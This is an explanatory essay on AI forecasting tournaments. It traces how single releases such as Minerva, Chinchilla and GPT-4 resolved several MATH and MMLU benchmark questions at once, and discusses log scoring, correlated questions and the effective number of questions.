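# When one AI breakthrough settles many forecasts at once

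## How one event can settle many forecasting questions

Forecasting contests on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people to give probabilities for future events, then score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Some contests run on public websites such as Metaculus, which anyone can join, and others on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Research groups also hold their own tournaments, often to compare domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI, with superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on earlier questions, usually short-term and geopolitical ones. In all of these contests, the organisers write rules in advance for deciding how each question came out, and their ruling is called the question's resolution.

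Many of the questions concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which developers test their systems. Benchmarks suit a contest because they produce a number that most people will accept. Recent surveys still use them. About half of a 2025 survey dealt with benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The survey announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again includes benchmark scores.

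A contest with many questions can give much less evidence about who forecasts well than the number of questions suggests, because one model release may determine several of the answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Google's language model Minerva raised the best published score on a mathematics benchmark from 6.9% to 50.3%. Everyone who had expected slow progress on that benchmark was wrong for the same reason. A release, method or result that determines the answers to several questions is a shared event. If most forecasters thought it unlikely, it is also a shared surprise.

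### The best score by any system

The most common benchmark question is the state-of-the-art question, which is about the best score any AI system will have reached by a set date. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who commissioned forecasts of this kind on Hypermind, defines the outcome in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) as the highest accuracy that anyone has credibly claimed for a machine-learning system.

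The answer to a state-of-the-art question is the highest score any model has reached, so a single new model can change it far more than it changes the average. Suppose thirty models average 50% on a test and the best scores 60%. If a new model scores 75%, the average rises by less than a point, but the answer to the state-of-the-art question rises by fifteen points on the day of the announcement. A forecaster can be right about nearly every laboratory and still miss badly, because the answer depends only on the top score.

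The record score on a benchmark also never goes down. Steinhardt's contest covered the same benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a high score in the first year became the lowest possible answer for each later year. A single early jump therefore shifts the answers to all four questions about a benchmark.

The eligibility rules allow a result to exist for months before most forecasters could know about it. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces the Hypermind rule for one benchmark. Developers must not have trained the model specifically on data from that benchmark, and they must report the score in a paper or through an official company channel. They need not release the model to the public. One participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 long before the public did, and had sat out the question for that reason.

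People can also disagree about what a question's rules allow. Another commenter pointed to a score of 84.3% on a mathematics benchmark by a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code, and saw nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded it. Someone replied that an earlier comment on a related question had ruled out calculators, since a short program can try a thousand candidate answers without much mathematical insight. The best score that Steinhardt had accepted a few weeks before was 69.6%, so the choice of rule changed the best score by almost fifteen percentage points, about as much as a good year's progress.

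### MATH and MMLU

MATH is one of two benchmarks that come up often in these contests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. The problems aren't multiple choice, so guessing would rarely succeed. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2.

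The best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave twenty of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved eighteen. With so few people and problems, the comparison is rough, but it places the early models far below any of the students. Bigger models hardly helped. On the trend at the time, a model would have needed around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%, and the largest model tested had 175 billion, or less than 10<sup>12</sup>. The paper concluded that large gains would take new algorithms. Anyone who accepted that had reasonable grounds to forecast slow progress, but also to worry about a sudden jump if somebody found such an algorithm.

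MMLU is broader and easier to score on. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to add one would choose 75.

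MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Most of the early models did little better than that, though the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9% and a smaller model tuned on other question-answering data reached 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. A score of 50% on MMLU is therefore a much weaker result than 50% on MATH.

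The benchmarks overlap in content, too. MMLU includes elementary, high-school and college mathematics, and nine of the ten subjects where GPT-3 scored lowest were scientific or technical subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. If a model learned to calculate reliably, its scores on both benchmarks would rise, and a forecaster who didn't expect this would underestimate both.

### Scoring a probability

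To compare forecasters, a contest needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, encourages exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% would average 0.72, but one who says 5% would average 0.80.

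A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Write S(p, q) for the average score of someone who reports probability p when the true probability is q. If higher scores are better, the rule is proper when S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the inequality because they treat scores as penalties. The literature uses both conventions, which often confuses readers.

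The log score is a proper scoring rule, and Metaculus bases its own scores on it. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is zero if that probability was 100% and negative if it was lower.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that any system will pass 50% on some benchmark by June, and another gives it 30%. If a system passes, the first forecaster scores ln 0.05 = −3.00 and the second ln 0.30 = −1.20, a gap of 1.8. If none does, the scores are ln 0.95 = −0.05 and ln 0.70 = −0.36, a gap of 0.3 in favour of the first. The first forecaster therefore needs about six questions like this to resolve "no" to make up for one that resolves "yes". That penalty for saying 5% is reasonable as long as the surprises come one at a time.

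Suppose instead that one release settles four such questions, and that each person gave the same probability on all four. The gap is now 7.2, and the first forecaster looks hopeless because of a single event. The log score has treated each question correctly, but it is a mistake to read the total as the result of four separate tests. Metaculus recognises this problem in its own tournaments. It describes its method as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions, and it typically changes the weight of a question that turns out to be highly correlated with others.

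For a benchmark score, forecasters usually spread their probability over a range of possible values. The log score then uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result. Contest reports often also give credible intervals. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, so a well-calibrated forecaster should miss about one time in ten. Several misses on one day don't necessarily show bad calibration if the same release caused them all.

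### Four kinds of shared outcome

Forecasting questions are most tightly linked when several platforms run them on the same event. Metaculus wrote its MMLU question to resolve identically to Hypermind's. It also ran two questions on MATH. Barnett (2021) posted *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which covered the best score by 2025, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covered several dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* records that a large tournament on existential risk included both benchmarks too. Later, a survey by the group AI Digest included a question on the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Copies of it appeared as Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* and as a prediction market with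 the same title. The market took AI Digest's own figure as its source, so the market and the survey depended on the same ruling as well as the same event.

Duplicate questions like these add no further evidence about AI progress, because they all depend on the same outcome. They are useful for comparing the crowds, since all of them face the same luck, but the comparison has to account for when each question opened. Barnett's question opened in December 2021, months before Minerva, and the other Metaculus question on MATH opened in July 2022, just after it.

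Forecasts are also linked, though more loosely, when one model sets records on several benchmarks. Minerva's developers announced records on MATH, GSM8k (a set of school word problems), and the scientific and technical part of MMLU in one paper. In mid-2023, the best scores on MATH and MMLU both relied on GPT-4. According to Steinhardt, the MMLU record needed only GPT-4 and a prompt with five worked examples, but for MATH a team also had to train the model further on mathematics. Steinhardt did not think this was obvious in advance, so even a forecaster who had foreseen GPT-4 perfectly could have missed the MATH record.

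Developers can also apply one method to several models. In majority voting, for example, the developer has a model solve the same problem many times and takes the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts tend to give many different answers, while right ones agree. Google's general-purpose model PaLM solved 56.5% of GSM8k with single attempts and 74.4% with a vote over forty. When Lewkowycz and colleagues applied the technique to Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on technical text, the score rose from 58.8% to 78.5%. Without voting, Minerva would have fallen well short of the existing GSM8k record. The extra training added only about two points on this benchmark, while voting added almost twenty. Someone who expected better models but overlooked voting would have forecast too low a score for both systems, and the one oversight would have looked like two separate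 misjudgements.

Finally, a common trend may link the questions, rather than a single event. Developers have for years trained larger models on more data, which has raised scores on many benchmarks. Steinhardt attributes the MMLU gain up to mid-2023 mainly to this kind of scaling. GPT-4 set the record, but if OpenAI had delayed it, some other large model would probably have raised the score before long. One test is to imagine the release arriving a few months late. If the forecasts would then have been right, they failed because of an event, but if they would only have failed later, the forecasters had probably misjudged the pace of the whole field. That is still one mistake, even if it affects forecasts on ten benchmarks, though it is stronger evidence about their judgement than bad luck with a release date.

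### How many questions there really are

A simple formula gives a sense of how much evidence the overlap removes. With n questions, and an average correlation r between the results on them, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

This is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated set. It equals n when the questions are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 1 when they are perfectly correlated (r = 1), as with exact copies of a question on several platforms.

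For ten questions with r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 10 divided by 5.5 is about 1.8, so the ten questions carry less information than two independent ones. Adding more of the same kind barely helps. At this correlation, even a hundred questions carry slightly less information than two independent ones.

Forecasters and organisers rarely know r for questions about AI. To measure it they would need many rounds of similar questions, but a question like the MMLU record for June 2023 resolves only once. Researchers have measured how closely models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, but the correlation between forecasters' errors could be higher or lower than that. This uncertainty matters because the ten questions count as about 3.6 independent questions if r is 0.2, and about 1.2 if r is 0.8.

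## Minerva and the first year of the Hypermind contest, 2021–2022

Steinhardt's research group commissioned its contest in August 2021, and Hypermind took entries until the end of September. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks at each of four yearly deadlines, which made sixteen benchmark questions. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise the action in a short video. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures how often an image classifier is still right after an attacker makes tiny changes to the picture to fool it. Forecasters also predicted how much computing power different countries and organisations would use.

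Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, with more money for the later deadlines. Hypermind recruited the forecasters, and 60 to 70 of them took part.

The record on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters' central predictions were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, found these predictions startlingly optimistic. He wrote in August 2021 that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

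The first deadline was 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Far above the 90% credible interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% credible interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Towards the upper end, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Towards the lower end, inside the interval |

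Two misses out of four is, alone, fairly weak evidence against the 90% intervals. If the intervals were sound and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would be 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 5%. If MATH and MMLU were certain to miss together or not at all, the chance would be about 11%. The size of the MATH miss is much harder to explain by chance. It also matters a good deal whether one event caused both misses, and answering that requires looking at where the records came from.

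### Which systems set the records

The MMLU forecast failed first, and Minerva was not the cause. In December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed to entries, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, already above the 57.1% that the forecasters expected for June 2022. They expected 63.4% in June 2023, so a straight line between the two forecasts reaches Gopher's score in about December 2022, a year after Gopher achieved it.

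DeepMind's training dataset for Gopher dates from November 2020, nine months before the contest opened. Some people at DeepMind may therefore have known roughly what the model could do while the Hypermind forecasters were still extrapolating from GPT-3.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Chinchilla model on 29 March 2022. The paper examined how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. Most laboratories had been building ever larger models while still training them on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After training more than 400 models of various sizes, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

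They tested this by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, for longer. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For Gopher that gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. With similar computing power, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The abstract gives Chinchilla's score as 67.5%, the figure Steinhardt recorded three months later as the contest result. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the Hypermind forecasts beside their own result and pointed out that Chinchilla had already beaten the forecast for June 2023.

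The MATH record came from Minerva, which a different team, at Google Research, published on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

The video record has little in common with the other two except its date. It probably belongs to *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022), first posted in March 2022. The researchers hid at least 90% of each video from a network and trained it to fill in the rest. Neighbouring frames look so alike that the network could have copied a hidden patch from the frame before, so they hid the same patches in every frame. The later version of the paper reports 75.4% on Something Something v2, a tenth of a point above the contest result. The team, from Nanjing University, Tencent and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used no language model and no data beyond the benchmark's own training videos.

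Scores on adversarial CIFAR-10 barely rose. In the usual version of the test, the attacker may change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps out of 255. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) cites a score of 65.87% from 2020, for a system trained with extra images. The record in June 2022 was 66.6%, a rise of less than a point in well over a year, while forecasters had expected about four and a half points. They had some reason for hope, because Rebuffi and colleagues had just raised the best score without extra images by seven points, to 64.2%. But Rebuffi and colleagues also wrote that progress had slowed dramatically over the previous two years, and a forecaster who took that seriously would have guessed lower.

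Steinhardt found the contrast worrying because robustness is a safety property, and it had lagged while capabilities advanced quickly. One benchmark in one year is limited evidence for that concern, but the CIFAR-10 result does show that the forecasters weren't simply too pessimistic about machine learning as a whole.

### One surprise or two

The two misses that people remember, on MATH and MMLU, came from different models. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU. Minerva builds on PaLM, a separate Google model, so each result would have been the same if the other model had never been published.

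Foresight about either benchmark, MMLU or MATH, would have given little help with the other. Chinchilla improved on Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Scaling Language Models* had already reported that larger models gained least in mathematics and logical reasoning, and said that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical problem. A forecaster who foresaw the benefit of better-balanced training could have been right about MMLU and still predicted 12% on MATH.

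The two misses share some causes. Both records came from very large language models, and Google paid for both. Both teams also gained a lot by changing the training text. DeepMind changed its quantity, and the Minerva team changed its subject matter. Anyone who underestimated Google's effort on language models that year was likely to forecast too low on both questions. For two questions with correlation *r*, the formula for the effective number of questions reduces to 2/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 would make these two worth about 1.3 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it was surely above zero and well below one.

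Any delay would also have made Minerva miss the deadline, whereas Chinchilla came out three months before it. Even if DeepMind had held Chinchilla back until July, Gopher would still have put the MMLU record at 60.0% or more. The central forecast would still have been too low, though the result might have fallen inside the 90% interval.

### If Minerva had appeared a day later

If Minerva had come out on 1 July, the MATH question would have resolved at the old record of 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. The contest would then have produced two underestimates and two overestimates, and commentators probably would not have called it a heavy defeat for the forecasters.

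The effect on the log score depends on how wide the forecast was. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster's curve for MATH was a simple bell curve centred on 12.7, with standard deviation σ. The log score at a result *x* is then

$$\ln p(x) = -\ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{(x-12.7)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 5 percentage points, the score is −3.2 if the record stays at 6.9% and −30.8 if it reaches 50.3%. With σ = 10, the scores are −3.4 and −10.3. Compared with the narrower forecast, the wider one would have scored 0.2 lower if Minerva had come out on 1 July and about 20 higher if it had come out on 30 June. Even the wider curve is about a thousand times lower at 50.3% than at 6.9%. Delaying Minerva by one day would have changed this forecaster's score more than any other event in the contest's first year.

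The forecasters were unlucky with the date of the first question, but that explains only part of their error. A day's delay would have saved only one of the four MATH forecasts, because Minerva's 50.3% also set a minimum for the three later deadlines and was far above the original forecasts for 2023 and 2024. The whole path of forecasts would have looked reasonable only if Google had held Minerva back until about the spring of 2025, so they were nearly three years out on the pace of progress.

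The published record was also oddly low. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's newest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1% on MATH. Before that, an outside group had tried the model on only 90 of the problems and had changed the format of the questions. If someone had run the full test in the spring of 2022 and published the result, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too low even without Minerva, so the forecasters also had to predict whether anyone would test the models that already existed.

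### How Minerva made its jump

The team made Minerva by further training PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of technical writing, roughly half from scientific papers and half from web pages that contained mathematics. Cleaning web pages often strips out or garbles formulas, so a model is trained on the words around an equation but not the equation itself. The team changed the cleaning process to keep the formulas intact.

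At test time the team showed the model four worked examples and had it write out a full solution before answering. One MATH problem asks where a line parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 crosses the vertical axis if it passes through the point (5, 10). Minerva wrote that the slope must also be 4, set up *y* − 10 = 4(*x* − 5), simplified this to *y* = 4*x* − 10, and answered −10. The solution supplied with the benchmark used a different method. The team then took the most common answer from 64 attempts for the largest model and 256 for the smaller ones.

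Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of model, which makes it possible to see roughly what each ingredient was worth on MATH.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added about 25 points and the voting about 17. Size mattered less than one might expect. The smallest Minerva, a twentieth the size of GPT-3, beat the forecast of 12.7% on single attempts. The middle one passed 40% with voting, though it had only a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>35</sup> parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues had projected for that score. They had been right that progress would take a new method, but hardly anyone expected one within about fifteen months.

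The score doesn't seem to be an artefact either. The team searched the training web pages for the 100 problems on which the middle-sized model's votes agreed most strongly, and found none of them. They changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. They also checked a sample of its solutions by hand, and estimated that about 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. That share rose to 30% on the hardest problems, so the headline figure slightly overstates the model's ability, though by far less than 37 points.

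### What a forecaster could have known in 2021

By the time the contest opened, there was evidence that training on mathematical text helped. Hendrycks and colleagues had released a large collection of exercises and solutions along with MATH, and found that a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained first on that collection, did about as well as one 130 times larger that had skipped it. A careful reader could have concluded that a large model with a lot of mathematical training would do better still. But both models scored only between 5% and 6%, and to predict Minerva's result the reader would have had to imagine the same method working at a scale nobody had tried.

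Hendrycks and colleagues found that models were less accurate when they wrote out their working before answering. Models did learn a little more from worked solutions than from bare answers, and they improved when given part of a correct solution as a hint. The paper described closing this gap as an interesting direction for research, but it gave forecasters little other reason for optimism.

Forecasters could only partly have anticipated majority voting. Programmers working on code-writing models had shown in 2021 that it helps to generate many attempts and choose among them, but Wang and colleagues didn't publish the simple vote that Minerva used until 2022, after the contest had closed to entries. The forecast would have been too low even without voting. With single attempts, Minerva would have scored 33.6%, which is above the forecast for 2024.

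One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters could have done better without foreseeing any of this. By the summer of 2021, researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, with little effort to get the best results from them. Scores on such new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. One example doesn't establish a base rate, which would require counting the benchmarks that stayed hard as well. But the advice to give a wide distribution when few people have tried a problem was available at the time, and it would have helped a lot.

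### Was the platform to blame?

Hypermind's forecasters may not have been able to follow that advice. The site limited how wide a distribution they could enter, and the limit varied from question to question for no obvious reason. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* remembered the limits as a severe constraint, and suspected that plotting the current record next to the question also lowered people's estimates.

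The best evidence on the caps comes from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries and reasoning at the time. His *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* puts him first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting site whose 2021 season included about fifty professionals. He expected slower progress on both MATH and MMLU than the Hypermind crowd did. In 2021, before anyone knew the results, he complained about the caps and said he would have made all his forecasts much wider if he could.

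After the results came out, Steinhardt used Lifland's MATH forecast to argue that the caps couldn't explain everything, but the chart he showed was from the wrong question. Lifland pointed this out, and added that the right chart looked hardly better and that his prediction had been poor. On MATH, Lifland had not used all the width the site allowed. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus permits, but he gave a 90% chance that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he had reached the width limit, and he gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's.

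Those are one person's guesses about what he would have done, made after he knew the results, but they fit the sizes of the errors. A cap narrows a forecast without necessarily moving its centre, so it can leave a result that is ten points off outside the forecast interval, as may have happened with MMLU. It can't explain much of an error of nearly 38 points.

The prizes were also small. Steinhardt worked out that the average participant stood to win about $20 per question. The average was lower for the first deadline, because the prize fund for all six topics was $3,000 in 2022 and only reached $12,000 by 2025. Split evenly, that $3,000 comes to $500 per topic, or $7 to $8 per participant. Few people would read the literature on language models for that amount. Lifland also noticed that forecasters competing for a fixed sum had no reason to share what they knew, and the question pages had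 very little discussion.

Steinhardt also commissioned a separate, better-paid forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. He paid them around $2,500, and they used software that accepted a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the MATH record in 2026, so they had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a score at least that high, even with four more years to reach it.

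Steinhardt inferred that 50.3% would have been much further out in the tail if he had asked Samotsvety about 2022. He is very likely right, but their 2026 forecast only limits the chance of reaching 50.3% by June 2022 to 25% at most. The record can't fall, so reaching that score by 2022 can't be more likely than reaching it by 2026. Whether they would have said 10% or 0.1% is unknown. Their 2026 forecast wasn't wrong, since events with a one-in-four chance happen all the time.

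The Hypermind crowd's central forecast for MATH was 52% in 2025, while Samotsvety's was below 50.3% for 2026. Samotsvety was therefore more pessimistic than the Hypermind volunteers, who were competing for small prizes, even though it had good pay, a good record and no cap on its distributions. If low pay or a clumsy interface had been the main cause of the MATH miss, one would expect Samotsvety to have been more optimistic. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so the two should not be counted as separate evidence. *AI forecasting two years in* provides more independent evidence, reporting that superforecasters in another tournament that summer also failed to anticipate Minerva.

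### Would researchers have done better?

Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. He had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high, but they turned out to be far too low, so his own would have been further off. He also believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, which would have made their forecasts less accurate still. Some of his students thought the difference was large. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from being able to do it.

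No researchers had recorded any forecasts. Steinhardt had written down his own view, but only in reaction to numbers he had already seen, and he knew what others thought only from conversation. He acknowledged this and invited researchers who felt maligned to register predictions for the following year. By 2023 he had partly changed his mind. AI experts did better than generalists in formal forecasts made after Minerva, and Steinhardt attributed the difference partly to who chose to take part and partly to effort, because the opinions he'd had in mind the year before were informal remarks in hallways.

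Hendrycks and colleagues and the Gopher team had both published warnings about relying on scale alone. Minerva's results did not contradict them, since most of its improvement came from different training text and from voting. But neither group gave a probability that somebody would find such a method by June 2022, which was what forecasters had to judge to answer the MATH question.

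## GPT-4 and the forecasts for 2023

At the contest's second deadline, 30 June 2023, the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both depended on GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that March, whereas two separate Google models had held the records a year earlier. Even so, few forecasters made the same mistake on both questions, and one crowd's forecast was close on MATH but about 14 points too low on MMLU.

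### How GPT-4 produced both records

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's MMLU score as 86.4%, from a prompt with five worked examples. The previous best published score was 75.2%, by Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training. GPT-4 also beat the published record on five of the six other benchmarks in the report's main comparison. The gains were uneven. The record rose from 85.6% to 95.3% on a test of everyday common sense but only from 65.8% to 67.0% on a test of Python programming, and GPT-4 fell 7.5 points short of the record on one reading test. A forecaster who knew that a much better model was coming would still have had to guess which benchmarks would show large gains.

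The MATH record took more work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), also at OpenAI, started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict the next token. They trained it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then had it attempt practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those so that it would write one step per line. The resulting model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem and scored 69.6% by majority vote.

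The research mainly aimed to find something better than a vote. Lightman and colleagues paid people to make about 800,000 judgements of individual steps in the model's solutions, then used these judgements to train a second model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 77%, but if one drops to 20%, the score falls to 16%. Choosing the solution with the highest score raised accuracy to 78.2%.

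Steinhardt rejected the 78.2% because the contest rules forbade training on the test set. The team had moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the second model's training data to get enough problems for the human judges. The official answer was therefore 69.6%, which has a standard error of about two percentage points because it comes from the remaining 500 test problems.

### The forecasts of July and August 2022

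On 17 July 2022, soon after the first-year results, Steinhardt registered his own predictions. He based them on a one-hour exercise with his research group and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. On MATH, he gave a 10% chance that the record would be 55% or less and a 10% chance that it would be 90% or more. On MMLU, he gave a 25% chance that it would be below 77% and a 25% chance that it would be above 89%. He admitted it was awkward that he would also judge any ambiguous result on MATH.

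| Benchmark | Result | Steinhardt's median | Metaculus median | Hypermind median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.6% | 73% | 74% | 64.1% |
| MMLU | 86.4% | 82% | Close to Steinhardt's | 72.5% |

The medians for the two crowds are the ones Steinhardt saw in July. He raised his own MATH median from 71% to 73% because of the Metaculus forecast, so his forecast and Metaculus's shouldn't count as independent successes.

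The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better than he had, because it expected somewhat faster progress and his larger error was on MMLU. He also pointed out that two questions are a very small sample. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have both results fall between the 34th and 66th percentiles only about one time in ten. Steinhardt may have been a little lucky, or his ranges may have been a little too wide.

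Hypermind's crowd arguably did best of all on MATH, where its distribution was narrower and still included the result, but the MMLU result was far outside its distribution. Its forecasters had less excuse than the others, because their question stayed open until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his numbers. He had also written that their MMLU median looked too low. A reader of his results wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021. If so, part of the MMLU error was a repeat of the first-year error.

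### Why the errors differed

Steinhardt's forecast allowed for a model like GPT-4, though he did not know which company would produce it. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across a broad range of tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%. For research aimed at mathematics, he guessed 1.1 important papers a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of no progress from either source. He put the chance at 12%, partly because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other too, and partly because a laboratory with a better model might not test it on MATH.

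Forecasters who assign a sensible probability to a big new model appearing can therefore have nearly unrelated errors on the questions that the model settles. Steinhardt's errors went in opposite directions, although two questions are too few to measure the correlation.

Hypermind's record is less reassuring than it looks. The 78.2% result on MATH was ineligible because Lightman and colleagues had used test problems for training. If it had counted, the crowd's median of 64.1% would have been 14.1 points too low, compared with 13.9 on MMLU, and both misses would have come from underestimating what people could do with GPT-4. The same result would have fallen at only about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast.

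How accurate the forecasts looked also depended on when results came out. Lightman and colleagues published in May, and with a delay of about a month they would have missed the deadline. The record might then have been close to Minerva's 50.3%, which was below Steinhardt's 10th percentile. If OpenAI had held back GPT-4 itself until July, the starting point for MMLU would have been 75.2%, less than three points from Hypermind's median. Other laboratories would probably have raised that somewhat by June, but Hypermind's forecast would still have looked much better and Steinhardt's somewhat worse.

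### Steinhardt's check of his reasoning

A forecaster can get the right number for the wrong reasons. Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could go back and check them.

For MATH he had listed the ways in which somebody might improve on Minerva:

| Possible source of improvement | Gain he expected, in points | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among solutions than majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | Gained about 9, but did not count |
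| More mathematical training text | About 5 | The new model trained on less |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | Probably happened, through training |
| A better balance of model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | Probably happened |
| A larger model | A couple | Probably happened |

He thought that if a large organisation seriously tried to improve on Minerva, the median gain would be 21 points. He also made an estimate from the trend in the record, which had been rising by nearly three points a month and at that rate would have reached 85% by June 2023. Because progress on new benchmarks often slows after one huge gain, he assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%. The two methods agreed closely, but this is weak support for either because he chose the 60% by judgement.

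The actual gain was 19.3 points, which Steinhardt rounded to 18. He guessed that 5 points came from a larger model, 4 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, 2 from more training text overall, and 8 from training the model on its own correct solutions. He subtracted 1 because Lightman and colleagues had used far less mathematical text than the Minerva team.

This breakdown is uncertain. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training method, so nobody outside the company could check the first three figures. The 8 points come from an earlier experiment in which similar training raised a different model's score on GSM8k from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues wrote that they meant this step only to teach the format, not new skills. They may have been wrong about its effect, but GPT-4 could also have been better at mathematics than Steinhardt assumed.

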